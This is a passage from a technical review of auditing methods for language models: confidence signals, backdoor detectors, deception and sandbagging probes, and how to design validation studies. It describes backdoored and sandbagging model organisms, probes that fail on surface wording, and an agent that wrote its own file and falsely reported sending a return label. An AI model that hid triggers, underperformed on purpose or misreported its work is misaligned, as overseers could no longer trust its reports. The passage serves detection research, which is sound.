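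*ConfGuard* (2025) monitors token confidence as the model generates text and stops the output when too many consecutive tokens have a top probability above a threshold. A model reciting a well-known poem or a standard licence could plausibly produce a similar run, so the method needs testing on harmless memorised text as well as on ordinary answers.

How well both approaches work depends on the kind of backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that ConfGuard becomes impractical when a trigger has several possible outputs, and that detectors of this kind fail on subtler outputs such as misinformation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a trigger based on meaning, an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts the model generated unprompted related to the backdoor,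 and that text would not have activated it. Because the test concerned leakage, entropy might still fall if an auditor found and used the trigger, but without a candidate trigger the auditor would have nothing to measure.

### The training of model organisms

Most of these tests use model organisms, and how researchers train an organism can change how easy it is to audit. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, then averaged the change in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

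δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before fine-tuning)

They translated this vector into the words it made more probable. For a model trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though the web text was unrelated to cats. With this information and up to five exchanges with the models, an automated investigator identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of organisms. An investigator limited to conversation did so in 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

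The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the traces. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can lower its loss by making that subject more active all the time. In support of this, removing the change along δ made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training for conversation, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces. Fine-tuning for a wider field, such as medicine, fell in between. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, though in some cases the model also learned the intended facts less well.

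A detector that works on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore be detecting traces that an ordinary model would lack. Some of the secret-word models that Torrielli and colleagues used came from the same published collection as organisms in this study. For their two larger oracles, however, they trained the target models on an equal mix of secret-word and ordinary conversations, and forced choice still had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.959.

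*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) compared seven training methods in 61 model organisms based on two small models. How easily tools could find the hidden behaviour depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour and the base model. Much of the variation remained after the researchers accounted for how strongly each organism showed the behaviour. Organisms were often harder to interpret when the data for the hidden behaviour was included in a normal post-training stage than when researchers fine-tuned the model on it afterwards.

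More realistic organisms are not always harder to audit, though. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 organisms from that collection with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next tokens. It worked better on organisms that had kept more of the base model's general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). In a new set of 163 organisms with hidden medical biases, the relation depended on the bias. Among organisms biased by race, a similar tool revealed more of the bias in those with better medical accuracy, but among organisms biased by gender, it revealed less in those with better conversational ability.

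Wang and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated data, in this case general conversations, made the organisms' written reasoning less like the base model's in all six comparisons. Their medical organisms already had almost no readable activation traces, so mixing could do little to reduce them. Minder and colleagues had mostly mixed in web text instead of conversations, which may also matter. An auditor who relies on a detector needs to know which training methods produced the organisms it was tested on, because no single method makes them realistic in every respect.

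These three studies tested interpretability tools, so they don't show how training methods affect token confidence or entropy. Researchers can separate the effect of the training from the effect of the behaviour by comparing model organisms with models that were given the same kind of training but learned something harmless.

### Comparisons for each audit target

The table sets the comparison that each target needs beside the main models in which researchers have tested the signal.

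| Target | Suspicious signal | Comparison needed | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Low token confidence, verbal confidence or sampling agreement | Right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions | Many open models and a few commercial ones |
| Lying | Low verbal confidence that the answer is true | Honest mistakes on similar questions | Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B |
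| Sandbagging on instruction | Low entropy of answer letters | The same model under unusual prompts that don't request underperformance | Llama-3-8B; Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini hardly underperformed |
| Sandbagging from training | High deception-probe scores | Honest models with similar ability and habits | Two sandbagging versions of Llama-3.3-70B and three honest models |
| Hidden secret | High confidence of an activation oracle in its answer | The same questions about models without a secret | Oracles based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
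| Memorised text | High probability of a passage | Similar passages the model never saw | OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Backdoor | Low output entropy or a long run of near-certain tokens | The same prompt without the trigger, and harmless text that is equally predictable | For Microsoft's scanner, models with about 270 million to 14 billion parameters, according to Particle News' *Microsoft releases scanner to detect backdoored open weight LLMs* |

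## Evidence from agents and deployed products

An auditor of a commercial product can use only the signals its interface returns. Many products are also agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as searching a database or issuing a refund, so an error can do harm before anyone reads the output. Most laboratory results on factual questions come from models that answer one question at a time, often with probabilities that the researchers can see.

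### Apple's on-device model

Apple lets outside developers build its language model, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device, into their apps. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* audited the general version that developers get. Apple's technical report gives results for a specialised version that developers can't use, so those results don't describe the model in other companies' apps. The interface returns text but no token probabilities.

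The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% for both right and wrong answers. The table shows how well different signals separated the two.

| Signal (AUROC) | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Balance of hedging and checking phrases | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length helped only in mathematics, probably because the model writes more when a problem is harder, while trivia answers need little working. On both tasks, agreement among five answers was better than any signal from a single answer. Verbal confidence was equally uninformative in three other small models on a larger set of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, so the problem is not specific to Apple.

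The auditors also tested whether a user could spot the errors. They trained a classifier on 15 visible features of each answer, including its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. On 3,019 high-confidence answers, of which 2,161 were wrong, the classifier's AUROC was 0.55.

A developer can still use sampling agreement by drawing five answers and withholding the reply when they disagree. On 103 factual questions, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

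| | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| With the check | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The check removed 54 of 59 wrong answers, but also 20 of 44 right ones. On 76 questions with false premises, such as those about things that don't exist, it cut the rate of confidently invented answers from 75% to 2.6%. Because it also withheld most answers to ordinary questions, this drop doesn't show that agreement detects false premises in particular.

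The auditors did not record which build of the model they tested. Apple can change the model in a software update, so these figures may not apply to the version on devices today.

### A product field called "confidence"

Some products return a number labelled "confidence" with each result. Decision models, for example, choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each, without writing any text. Companies use them to route messages or block harmful requests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested five open-weight models of this kind. They resemble Jev, the commercial product that introduced the format, but the audit did not test Jev.

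In four of the models, the confidence field was one minus the normalised entropy of the option probabilities:

c = 1 − H(p) / ln K

K is the number of options. Delaunay compared this formula with the returned value on 600 predictions, and the two matched to the limit of computer precision. In one example, a model sorts an emergency patient into one of three groups, with probabilities of 0.896 for "immediate", 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent". The field follows in two steps:

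H = −(0.896 ln 0.896 + 0.061 ln 0.061 + 0.043 ln 0.043) = 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 = 0.404

c = 1 − 0.404 / ln 3 = 1 − 0.404 / 1.099 = 0.632

The formula measures only how concentrated the probabilities are, which matches the description in the provider's documentation. It doesn't include how often the model is right, so the field doesn't show that the model has a 63% chance of being right, though a user might read it that way. If the remaining 0.104 all went to "urgent", the field would rise to 0.696 even though the probability of the chosen option stayed the same.

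The fifth model, Clef-27B, uses a different formula under the same name. It takes the highest probability and rescales it so that an even split gives zero:

c = (max p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For the same patient, this gives (0.896 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.844. A rule such as "send everything below 0.7 to a doctor" would therefore refer the patient under the first formula but not the second.

The top probability is a better guide than the confidence field, but it isn't always the chance of being right either. On ordinary questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest model's top probability averaged 0.848, and the model was right 86.3% of the time. On questions where overlapping words suggest the wrong answer, its top probability averaged 0.876, but it was right only 66.3% of the time. On these misleading questions, the top probability ranked right answers above wrong ones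 with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.589 for the confidence field.

The probabilities can also change when a developer asks two questions in one request to save time. In the smallest model, a yes-or-no answer flipped on 22.4% of 450 inputs when another question about the same text came first. The rate was 0.9% when either the yes-or-no question came first or the other question was irrelevant. In a larger model from the same family, 0.2% of answers flipped when the other question about the text came first. An auditor who tests questions one at a time may therefore measure different probabilities from those the product uses.

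### Stated confidence and action

An auditor of an agent also wants to know whether the model's confidence predicts its actions. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence with actions in seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models. All seven are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current agents.

In the first experiment, the models estimated the probability of future events and then bet up to $100 at the odds of a prediction market. Suppose a model believes an event has a probability p of 0.7 and the market price m is 0.5. To maximise expected winnings, it should bet all $100 on "yes". To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses more heavily, it should bet the fraction

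f = (p − m) / (1 − m) = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

or $40. In both cases it should bet on "yes", so the side of the bet is a simple test of consistency.

Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. All the models except Gemma always chose the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so they understood the task. Even if seeing the market price moved a model's estimate part of the way toward that price, the estimate would still favour the same side. The models also mostly chose the same side under both goals, so the inconsistency was not just random variation.

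In the second experiment, the models could answer a trivia question themselves or call a search tool. The prompt described the tool's answers as reliably correct and instructed the models to search only if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was close to zero for Mistral's verbal confidence and Llama's token confidence.

In the third experiment, each model was told that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should keep its high-confidence answers and reconsider the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came closest, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

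Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The average rank correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17 across seven models, which are too few for a precise estimate. But the link between confidence and action depends on the action, since Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence was a good predictor of whether it would decline to answer a multiple-choice question.

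Pal and colleagues asked for confidence in one conversation and observed searches in another, and confidence can change with the prompt, so the gap doesn't prove that a model ignores its beliefs. Still, an auditor who has measured a model's confidence on a question set can't assume that an agent built on that model will search, ask for help or stop when the measured confidence is low.

### Another model's token probabilities

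When an agent's own token probabilities are unavailable, an auditor can have a second, open model read what the agent was about to do and use that model's probabilities instead. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, tested such surrogates on tool calls, the structured commands that agents send to other software. The surrogate receives the conversation, the description of the available tools and the proposed call. The researchers computed several scores from it, including these three:

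- The verdict works like P(True), except that the surrogate judges a call that another model wrote.
- The likelihood score is the log-probability that the surrogate gives to the values in the call, such as a date or an amount.
- The request-dependent score subtracts the log-probability of the same values when the surrogate doesn't see the user's request:

score = log P(values | full context) − log P(values | context without the request)

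The subtraction matters when a common value is wrong. Suppose a user asks for a price in Swiss francs. The surrogate gives "USD" a log-probability of −0.5 with the request and −0.2 without it, and gives "CHF" −0.7 with the request and −4.0 without it. The likelihood score is slightly higher for USD, the wrong currency, but the request-dependent score is −0.3 for USD and 3.3 for CHF.

On a standard test of tool calls, the verdict predicted whether three agents from two model families were correct, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77. The agents' own stated confidence did about as well. On a second test, where most errors were in the values, the surrogate's request-dependent score reached 0.72 to 0.79 and beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28. On 139 programming problems, a larger surrogate reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for another agent's stated confidence.

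Sampling agreement, the best signal in the Apple audit, worked poorly for some of these agents. Two agents repeated exactly the same call in 94% to 96% of new samples, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62 for these two agents, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate. For two agents that varied their calls more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the surrogate was not clearly better. An auditor should therefore check how much a model's answers vary before relying on agreement.

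The surrogate's scores can also be higher for wrong calls than for correct ones, as the likelihood score is in the currency example. Zhao and colleagues therefore use labelled calls from each kind of task to decide whether a high score indicates a correct or a wrong call. The verdict was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.517, when the user had left out a required detail.

They also returned the score to the agent after each step. This raised the success rate on command-line tasks from 39.9% to 51.8%, significantly more than returning a random number did. On a set of app-based tasks, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but a random number helped just as much. The second gain therefore did not come from information in the score, although it would have looked like evidence for the surrogate without the random-number control.

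The method applies only to actions that someone can judge by reading them. A refund may match the request and still be wrong because the parcel arrived, and the surrogate can't detect this unless the conversation mentions the delivery. The surrogate's probabilities also don't show what the agent represents as true, so they can't be used to test whether it is lying. Zhao and colleagues withheld the names of the agents, so readers can't tell which commercial products the results describe.

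### Confidence and the length of reasoning

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and some methods combine the token probabilities into one score. DeepConf, for example, averages confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and keeps the lowest average. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether this score measures anything besides the length of the reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters attempted each of 500 problems 16 times, for a total of 8,000 attempts.

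Mallappa compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not affect the result. The last row shows the result after subtracting the part of the score explained by a linear fit to log length.

| Score (AUROC) | Competition mathematics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter ranked as better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
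| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did as well as confidence or better, and the confidence score fell to chance once length was removed.

The cause is partly arithmetical. Longer reasoning gives the score more chances to reach a low value, just as the lowest of ten dice averages about 1.2 while the lowest of two averages about 2.5. The model's confidence drifts slowly, so low stretches remain even after averaging over a window. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging would nearly eliminate the effect. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within each attempt, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the score fell much less as the attempt got longer.

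The evidence covers one small model, and only 31 competition problems and 96 school problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, so it doesn't show that token confidence is useless in general. A related measure based on rapid fluctuations in confidence still had a weak signal, about 0.55, after the effect of length was removed. But length also had some predictive value in the Apple audit and in Mason and Anand's tests, so an auditor should report it as a baseline for any score computed from long outputs.

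### Access to commercial models

Zhao and colleagues write that the frontier chat interfaces used for agents hide token probabilities. They don't name the providers, and none of these studies surveys what each major provider exposes today. Access has varied between models and over time. GPT-4 exposed no probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues tested it, but Pal and colleagues report token-based confidence for GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models. An auditor therefore has to check the documentation for the exact model and version.

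A provider may return a model's written reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all. An auditor can't use a summary to control for the length of the full reasoning, because the two lengths may differ greatly. A judge that looks for lies could also miss evidence that the summary leaves out.

| Access | What an auditor can measure |
|---|---|
| Final answers and actions | Verbal confidence, sampling agreement, answer length, consistency between confidence and action |
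| The agent's full context as well | A surrogate's token probabilities |
| Full reasoning as well | Length of the reasoning, signs of lying in the text |
| Token probabilities | Token confidence, entropy, P(True) |
| Weights or activations | Activation probes and other tools that read the network's internal state |

The surrogate needs the context that the agent had, including any hidden instructions and the descriptions of its tools. The company that operates the agent has this information, but an outside auditor may not.

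### Natural-language autoencoders in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

A developer can examine its own models' internal activations. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it using natural-language autoencoders, which put those activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method and its use in the audit.

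An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation vector h and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector ĥ close to the original, and the researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

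FVE = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

h̄ is the average activation. The value is 0 if the second model always returns this average and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. This shows that the descriptions carry information about the activations, but not that each statement in them is true.

In one case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and long before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

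In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and these also showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool result. Token confidence could not have explained this, because a high probability for "491" doesn't show where the number came from.

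The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model reported 491. The researchers interpret this as the model noticing the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The attribution graphs support the account of where the answer came from, but they don't establish what the model intended.

Such checks are necessary because the descriptions often contain false statements, even about the text the model has just read. Statements about the general subject are more reliable than specific details, and statements that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, predicts similar problems with J-Lens, a different tool that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. The reviewer expects J-Lens to help auditors mainly by suggesting hypotheses, while producing many false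 positives and missing some important things. The review mentions natural-language autoencoders only as a comparison, but they played the same role in the two Opus 4.6 cases, where their descriptions suggested an explanation that other evidence supported.

### Deployed answers whose truth is unknown

In the arithmetic case, the researchers knew the right answer because they had written the problem. A product's ordinary usage records rarely include right answers. Without them, an auditor can measure average confidence, refusals, answer length and agreement, but not accuracy, calibration or AUROC.

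Agreement between repeated answers does not show how accurate a product is. Suppose two products each answer 1,000 customer questions five times, and in each product the five answers agree on 900 questions. In the first product, 850 of those 900 consistent answers are right. In the second, only 500 are, because the model repeats errors it learned from its training data. Similarly, if a product's average stated confidence falls from 90% to 80% over a month, the cause could be an update, harder questions or a change in the prompt, and accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

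User complaints provide the correct answers for some cases, but those cases are not a random sample. If users report 50 errors among 10,000 answers, there are 500 errors in total if they report one in ten, but 5,000 if they report one in a hundred. Users probably report obvious errors most often, so a signal that detects the reported errors may still miss errors that look plausible.

Even a developer with full access to a model doesn't know what it believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. They had no direct record of its belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it, such as how realistic the test prompts were. The share of transcripts whose descriptions mentioned a test generally moved in the expected direction.

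The researchers treat this share as a relative measure, not as the model's degree of belief. It depends on their rule of flagging a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens has such a description. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be flagged by mistake. With 200 tokens, the figure would be 18% for the same model. The measure can also miss suspicions that the model states openly. In one test, more transcripts contained a written suspicion than a description that mentioned one, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage containing the suspicion.

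## What a validation study would have to show

Auditors rarely know which of a deployed model's answers are right, so they have to learn beforehand how far to trust a confidence signal, using cases where they know the right answer. A validation study measures this for a stated use. If the signal is supposed to work in any language model, the hardest part of the study is sampling the models, because even thousands of questions reveal little about untested models.

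### Fixing the claim

Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call such a property a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to abilities such as mathematical skill, which researchers can only infer from test scores. A measure has construct validity to the extent that evidence supports reading its values as measurements of the construct. That evidence can be convergent, meaning that different measures of the construct agree, or discriminant, meaning that the measure stays the same when some other property changes and the construct does not.

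A high AUROC provides no discriminant evidence, as Klein (2026) demonstrates in *Decodability Is Not Validity* with a short argument. Applied to lies, let T be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and let N be 1 if the answer contains the words "I don't know" and 0 otherwise. Compare two signals:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Every lie scores at least 1 under s₂, and every honest answer scores at most 0.5. Both signals therefore have an AUROC of 1, but s₂ also depends on the wording. If a new model's lies and honest answers differ less clearly in T, the wording could determine which answers an auditor flags.

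Klein found large differences of this kind between real probes. One set of probes estimated from a restaurant review whether the writer liked the service. In their training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved a probe's service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between its scores for good and bad service, depending on the probe. The probes all had statistically equivalent AUROCs. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated removed much of the effect.

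The claim should therefore name the target, the models it covers, the properties most likely to be confused with the target, and the decision a flag would support. "Lying" may be too broad a target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108, although the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

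### Ground truth that doesn't depend on the signal

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They point to models that give false answers by reflex and to role-play, where a model playing a secret agent may treat the prompt as fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, so its false statements about itself may have been sincere.

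An auditor can investigate by changing the situation and observing the model's behavior. After many role-play prompts, Gemini returned to its own identity when the researchers told it to stop role-playing, which suggests that it had not adopted the character's beliefs. An auditor would have to repeat such checks for each model. Smith and colleagues warn that a test scenario may work for one model but not another, because models interpret the same instructions differently.

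A validation study can also test for behavior that can be checked against a record. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an agent tells the user with the log of its actions. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Comparing that report with the log is enough to establish that it was misleading, without measuring the agent's confidence or activations. The comparison doesn't establish intent, and a second model classifies the reports, so some classifications may be wrong. But an auditor checking whether an agent reports its work accurately may not need to determine its intent.

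Ground truth can depend on the signal in less obvious ways. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning favour detectors that read the same reasoning, as in the tests on trained lies. Labels based on the prompt similarly favour detectors that respond to the prompt. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe with an AUROC of at least 0.998 detected which kind of system prompt the model had received, but could not distinguish successful from failed attempts to make the model deceive.

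### Baselines and negative controls

A signal is useful to an auditor only if it adds information that simpler methods don't provide. A study should at least compare it with response length, output confidence, and a classifier given only the question. Output confidence accounted for more than half of the apparent signal in Carmichael's activation probes. For lies, the wording of the answer is another baseline.

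*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how well wording alone can distinguish lies from honest answers. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B told 139 lies to avoid answering hazardous questions, and 125 of them were denials of knowledge. Most of its honest answers were not denials. A rule that checked only whether an answer denied knowledge had an AUROC of 0.916. A trained activation probe reached 0.936, only slightly better than the rule.

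The researchers then kept only responses that read "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest answers with identical wording. They tested three detectors built from the model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. These detectors had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. One in 40 randomly chosen directions exceeded 0.733, so the detectors did no better than the best random directions. A fourth detector, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody can answer, reached 0.793. This is better evidence of a signal about knowledge, though the questions that led to lies still differed from those that led to honest answers.

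Random directions are a negative control, a test in which a signal should detect nothing. Klein's negative control was a placebo edit, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and typically moved the scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between the two classes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes that are supposed to measure whether a model detects that it is being tested. A direction built to carry no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score, because the two groups of test prompts differed in surface form.

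Without such controls, even a precise and repeatable result can be an artifact of the method. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) retracts a finding of an abrupt change in behaviour, measured to three decimal places, because the change came from the probe and not from any language model. The same probe also detected a real change during a model's training, so the researchers had to check each quantity separately.

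A favourable result can also remain ambiguous after controls are applied. In *Rift* (2026), a deception probe built on Qwen also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, which is evidence that different model families share a signal. For Phi-3, however, the researchers could not separate the effect of deception from that of prompt length.

### Counterfactual tests of auditing tools

A tool can produce accurate information that doesn't help the person who uses it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured this directly. They looked for unexpected behaviour in language models, then changed one part of the prompt and drew new responses to see whether the behaviour changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

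Another model then had to predict, from the original transcript, whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. These labels came from repeated sampling, so they didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the activations.

The predictor worked either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders, and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of described features. None of the tools improved its predictions, and this held for predictors from three developers. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

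Such tools have clearly helped in audits of narrowly fine-tuned models, whose activations contain readable traces of the training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that ordinary behaviour often has a cause already visible in the prompt. They also re-examined the published case studies of natural-language autoencoders, including the unexpected Russian replies and the ignored calculator result. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the autoencoder's explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

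The experiment can cover only questions that someone could answer by editing the prompt. Tools may be more useful where no such edit exists, but nobody can check them this way in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues did not test confidence signals. An auditor could test one with the same design by giving some investigators only the transcripts and others the transcripts with confidence scores, then comparing how many verified lies each group finds.

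### Models as the sample

A study of one model can support a claim about that model, but a claim about language models in general requires a sample of models. Asking one model more questions makes the measurement of that model more precise without showing how common the result is among other models.

Suppose a signal's true AUROC varies between models with a standard deviation b, and that the limited number of questions adds an independent error with standard deviation e to each measurement. With m models, the standard error of the average AUROC is

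SE = √((b² + e²) / m)

If b is 0.10, e is 0.02 and m is 4, the standard error is 0.051. An unlimited number of questions would reduce it only to 0.050. Testing 16 models with the original number of questions would reduce it to 0.025.

The same problem can affect prompts. Noël built 36 versions of the test-awareness probe with different pairs of prompts and applied them to four sizes of Qwen2.5. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. The usual design, which uses one pair of prompts, had a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. More test questions could raise this to at most 0.021, but more prompts could raise it to 0.541. The models' share of the variance could be larger in a more varied sample, since four sizes of one family may not differ much, but a study that compares models still needs to vary its prompts.

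When a signal passes in every family tested, a simple formula gives the largest share of families in which it could still fail. Let f be the true share of failures. If researchers pick n families independently at random, the probability that all of them pass is

(1 − f)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, one rules out any value of f for which this probability is below 0.05. The largest remaining value satisfies

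(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

and therefore

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine families, 0.05^(1/9) is 0.717, so f is 28%. Each row of the table assumes that the signal passed in every family.

| Independent families tested | Share of families that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 31 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure raises the bound considerably. One detector from Al Zami and colleagues identified new kinds of lies better than standard probes did in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but not in Qwen. If these four were a random sample of model families, the detector could lack this advantage in up to 75% of families. With one failure among nine families, the bound would be 43%.

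Several sizes of one family do not count as independent because they usually share training text, a tokenizer and much of the training recipe. If a signal depends on one of these, it may pass in every size or fail in every size. If researchers test three sizes in each of three families, and the sizes within each family always agree, the nine models provide only three independent results, and the bound is 63% instead of 28%. The 31 models in the UK AI Security Institute's study of lie detectors included several versions of Gemma, so even if a detector had passed in all 31, the bound would be higher than 9%.

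Models with different names may not be independent. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B among five distinct families, although the DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further. A study should therefore record where each model's weights and training data came from.

Different sizes are still worth testing, because a signal can work at one size and fail at another, as Carmichael's did in Llama. A cautious study would sample small and large models from each family, include different training recipes, and pass the family only if the signal works in every model sampled. It would also have to define a pass beforehand, for example as detecting at least half of the lies with a false positive rate of at most 1%. The bound assumes that each verdict is correct and covers only the kinds of families sampled, so it may not hold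 for a future model trained in a new way.

### Frozen thresholds

Pre-registration, as in the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, is one safeguard against choosing a layer, prompt or threshold after seeing the results on new models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose the layer for each of ten probes using separate data from the base model, then kept it fixed when applying the probes to the fine-tuned model.

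A study can fix in advance either the threshold itself, such as flagging every score above 0.7, or the procedure for setting it. Cooney and colleagues fixed the procedure, setting a separate threshold for each model at a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary requests. This adjusts for models with generally higher or lower scores, but it can still fail when the audited answers differ from the ordinary ones. Al Zami and colleagues used this procedure for the probe with an AUROC of 0.936, and the probe flagged none of the 139 lies. By the same formula as for families, its true detection rate at this threshold could be at most 2.1%.

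Even a threshold set on honest answers to the same kind of questions would have missed most lies. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of their six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on average in any of the four models.

### Rare lies and shifting thresholds

The corrected Apollo probe detected 73.2% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a lie. With a share of lies π, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

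πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) = 0.001 × 0.732 / (0.001 × 0.732 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.068

or about 7%. Among 100,000 responses, the probe would flag 73 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. To make half the flags right at this detection rate, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.07%. Confirming such a low rate at 95% confidence takes about 4,100 independent honest answers without a single false alarm.

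These figures change if scores shift between models. Suppose the scores of honest answers and of lies are each normally distributed with the same spread, and a new model's scores are all half a standard deviation higher or lower than the old model's, but the threshold stays the same.

| Scores in the new model | Lies flagged, of 100 | Honest answers flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flags that are right |
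|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73 | 999 | 7% |
| Higher | 87 | about 3,390 | 2.5% |
| Lower | 55 | about 235 | 19% |

The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases. With higher scores, the auditor has to read more than three times as many responses. With lower scores, the flags are more reliable, but the probe misses 45 lies instead of 27. An auditor who assumes the old error rates still apply would misjudge the number of lies whether the scores are higher or lower. A validation study should therefore report the false positive and detection rates in each new model at the frozen threshold, along with the share of lies used to calculate any predictive value.

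### Changes to the model and the measurement

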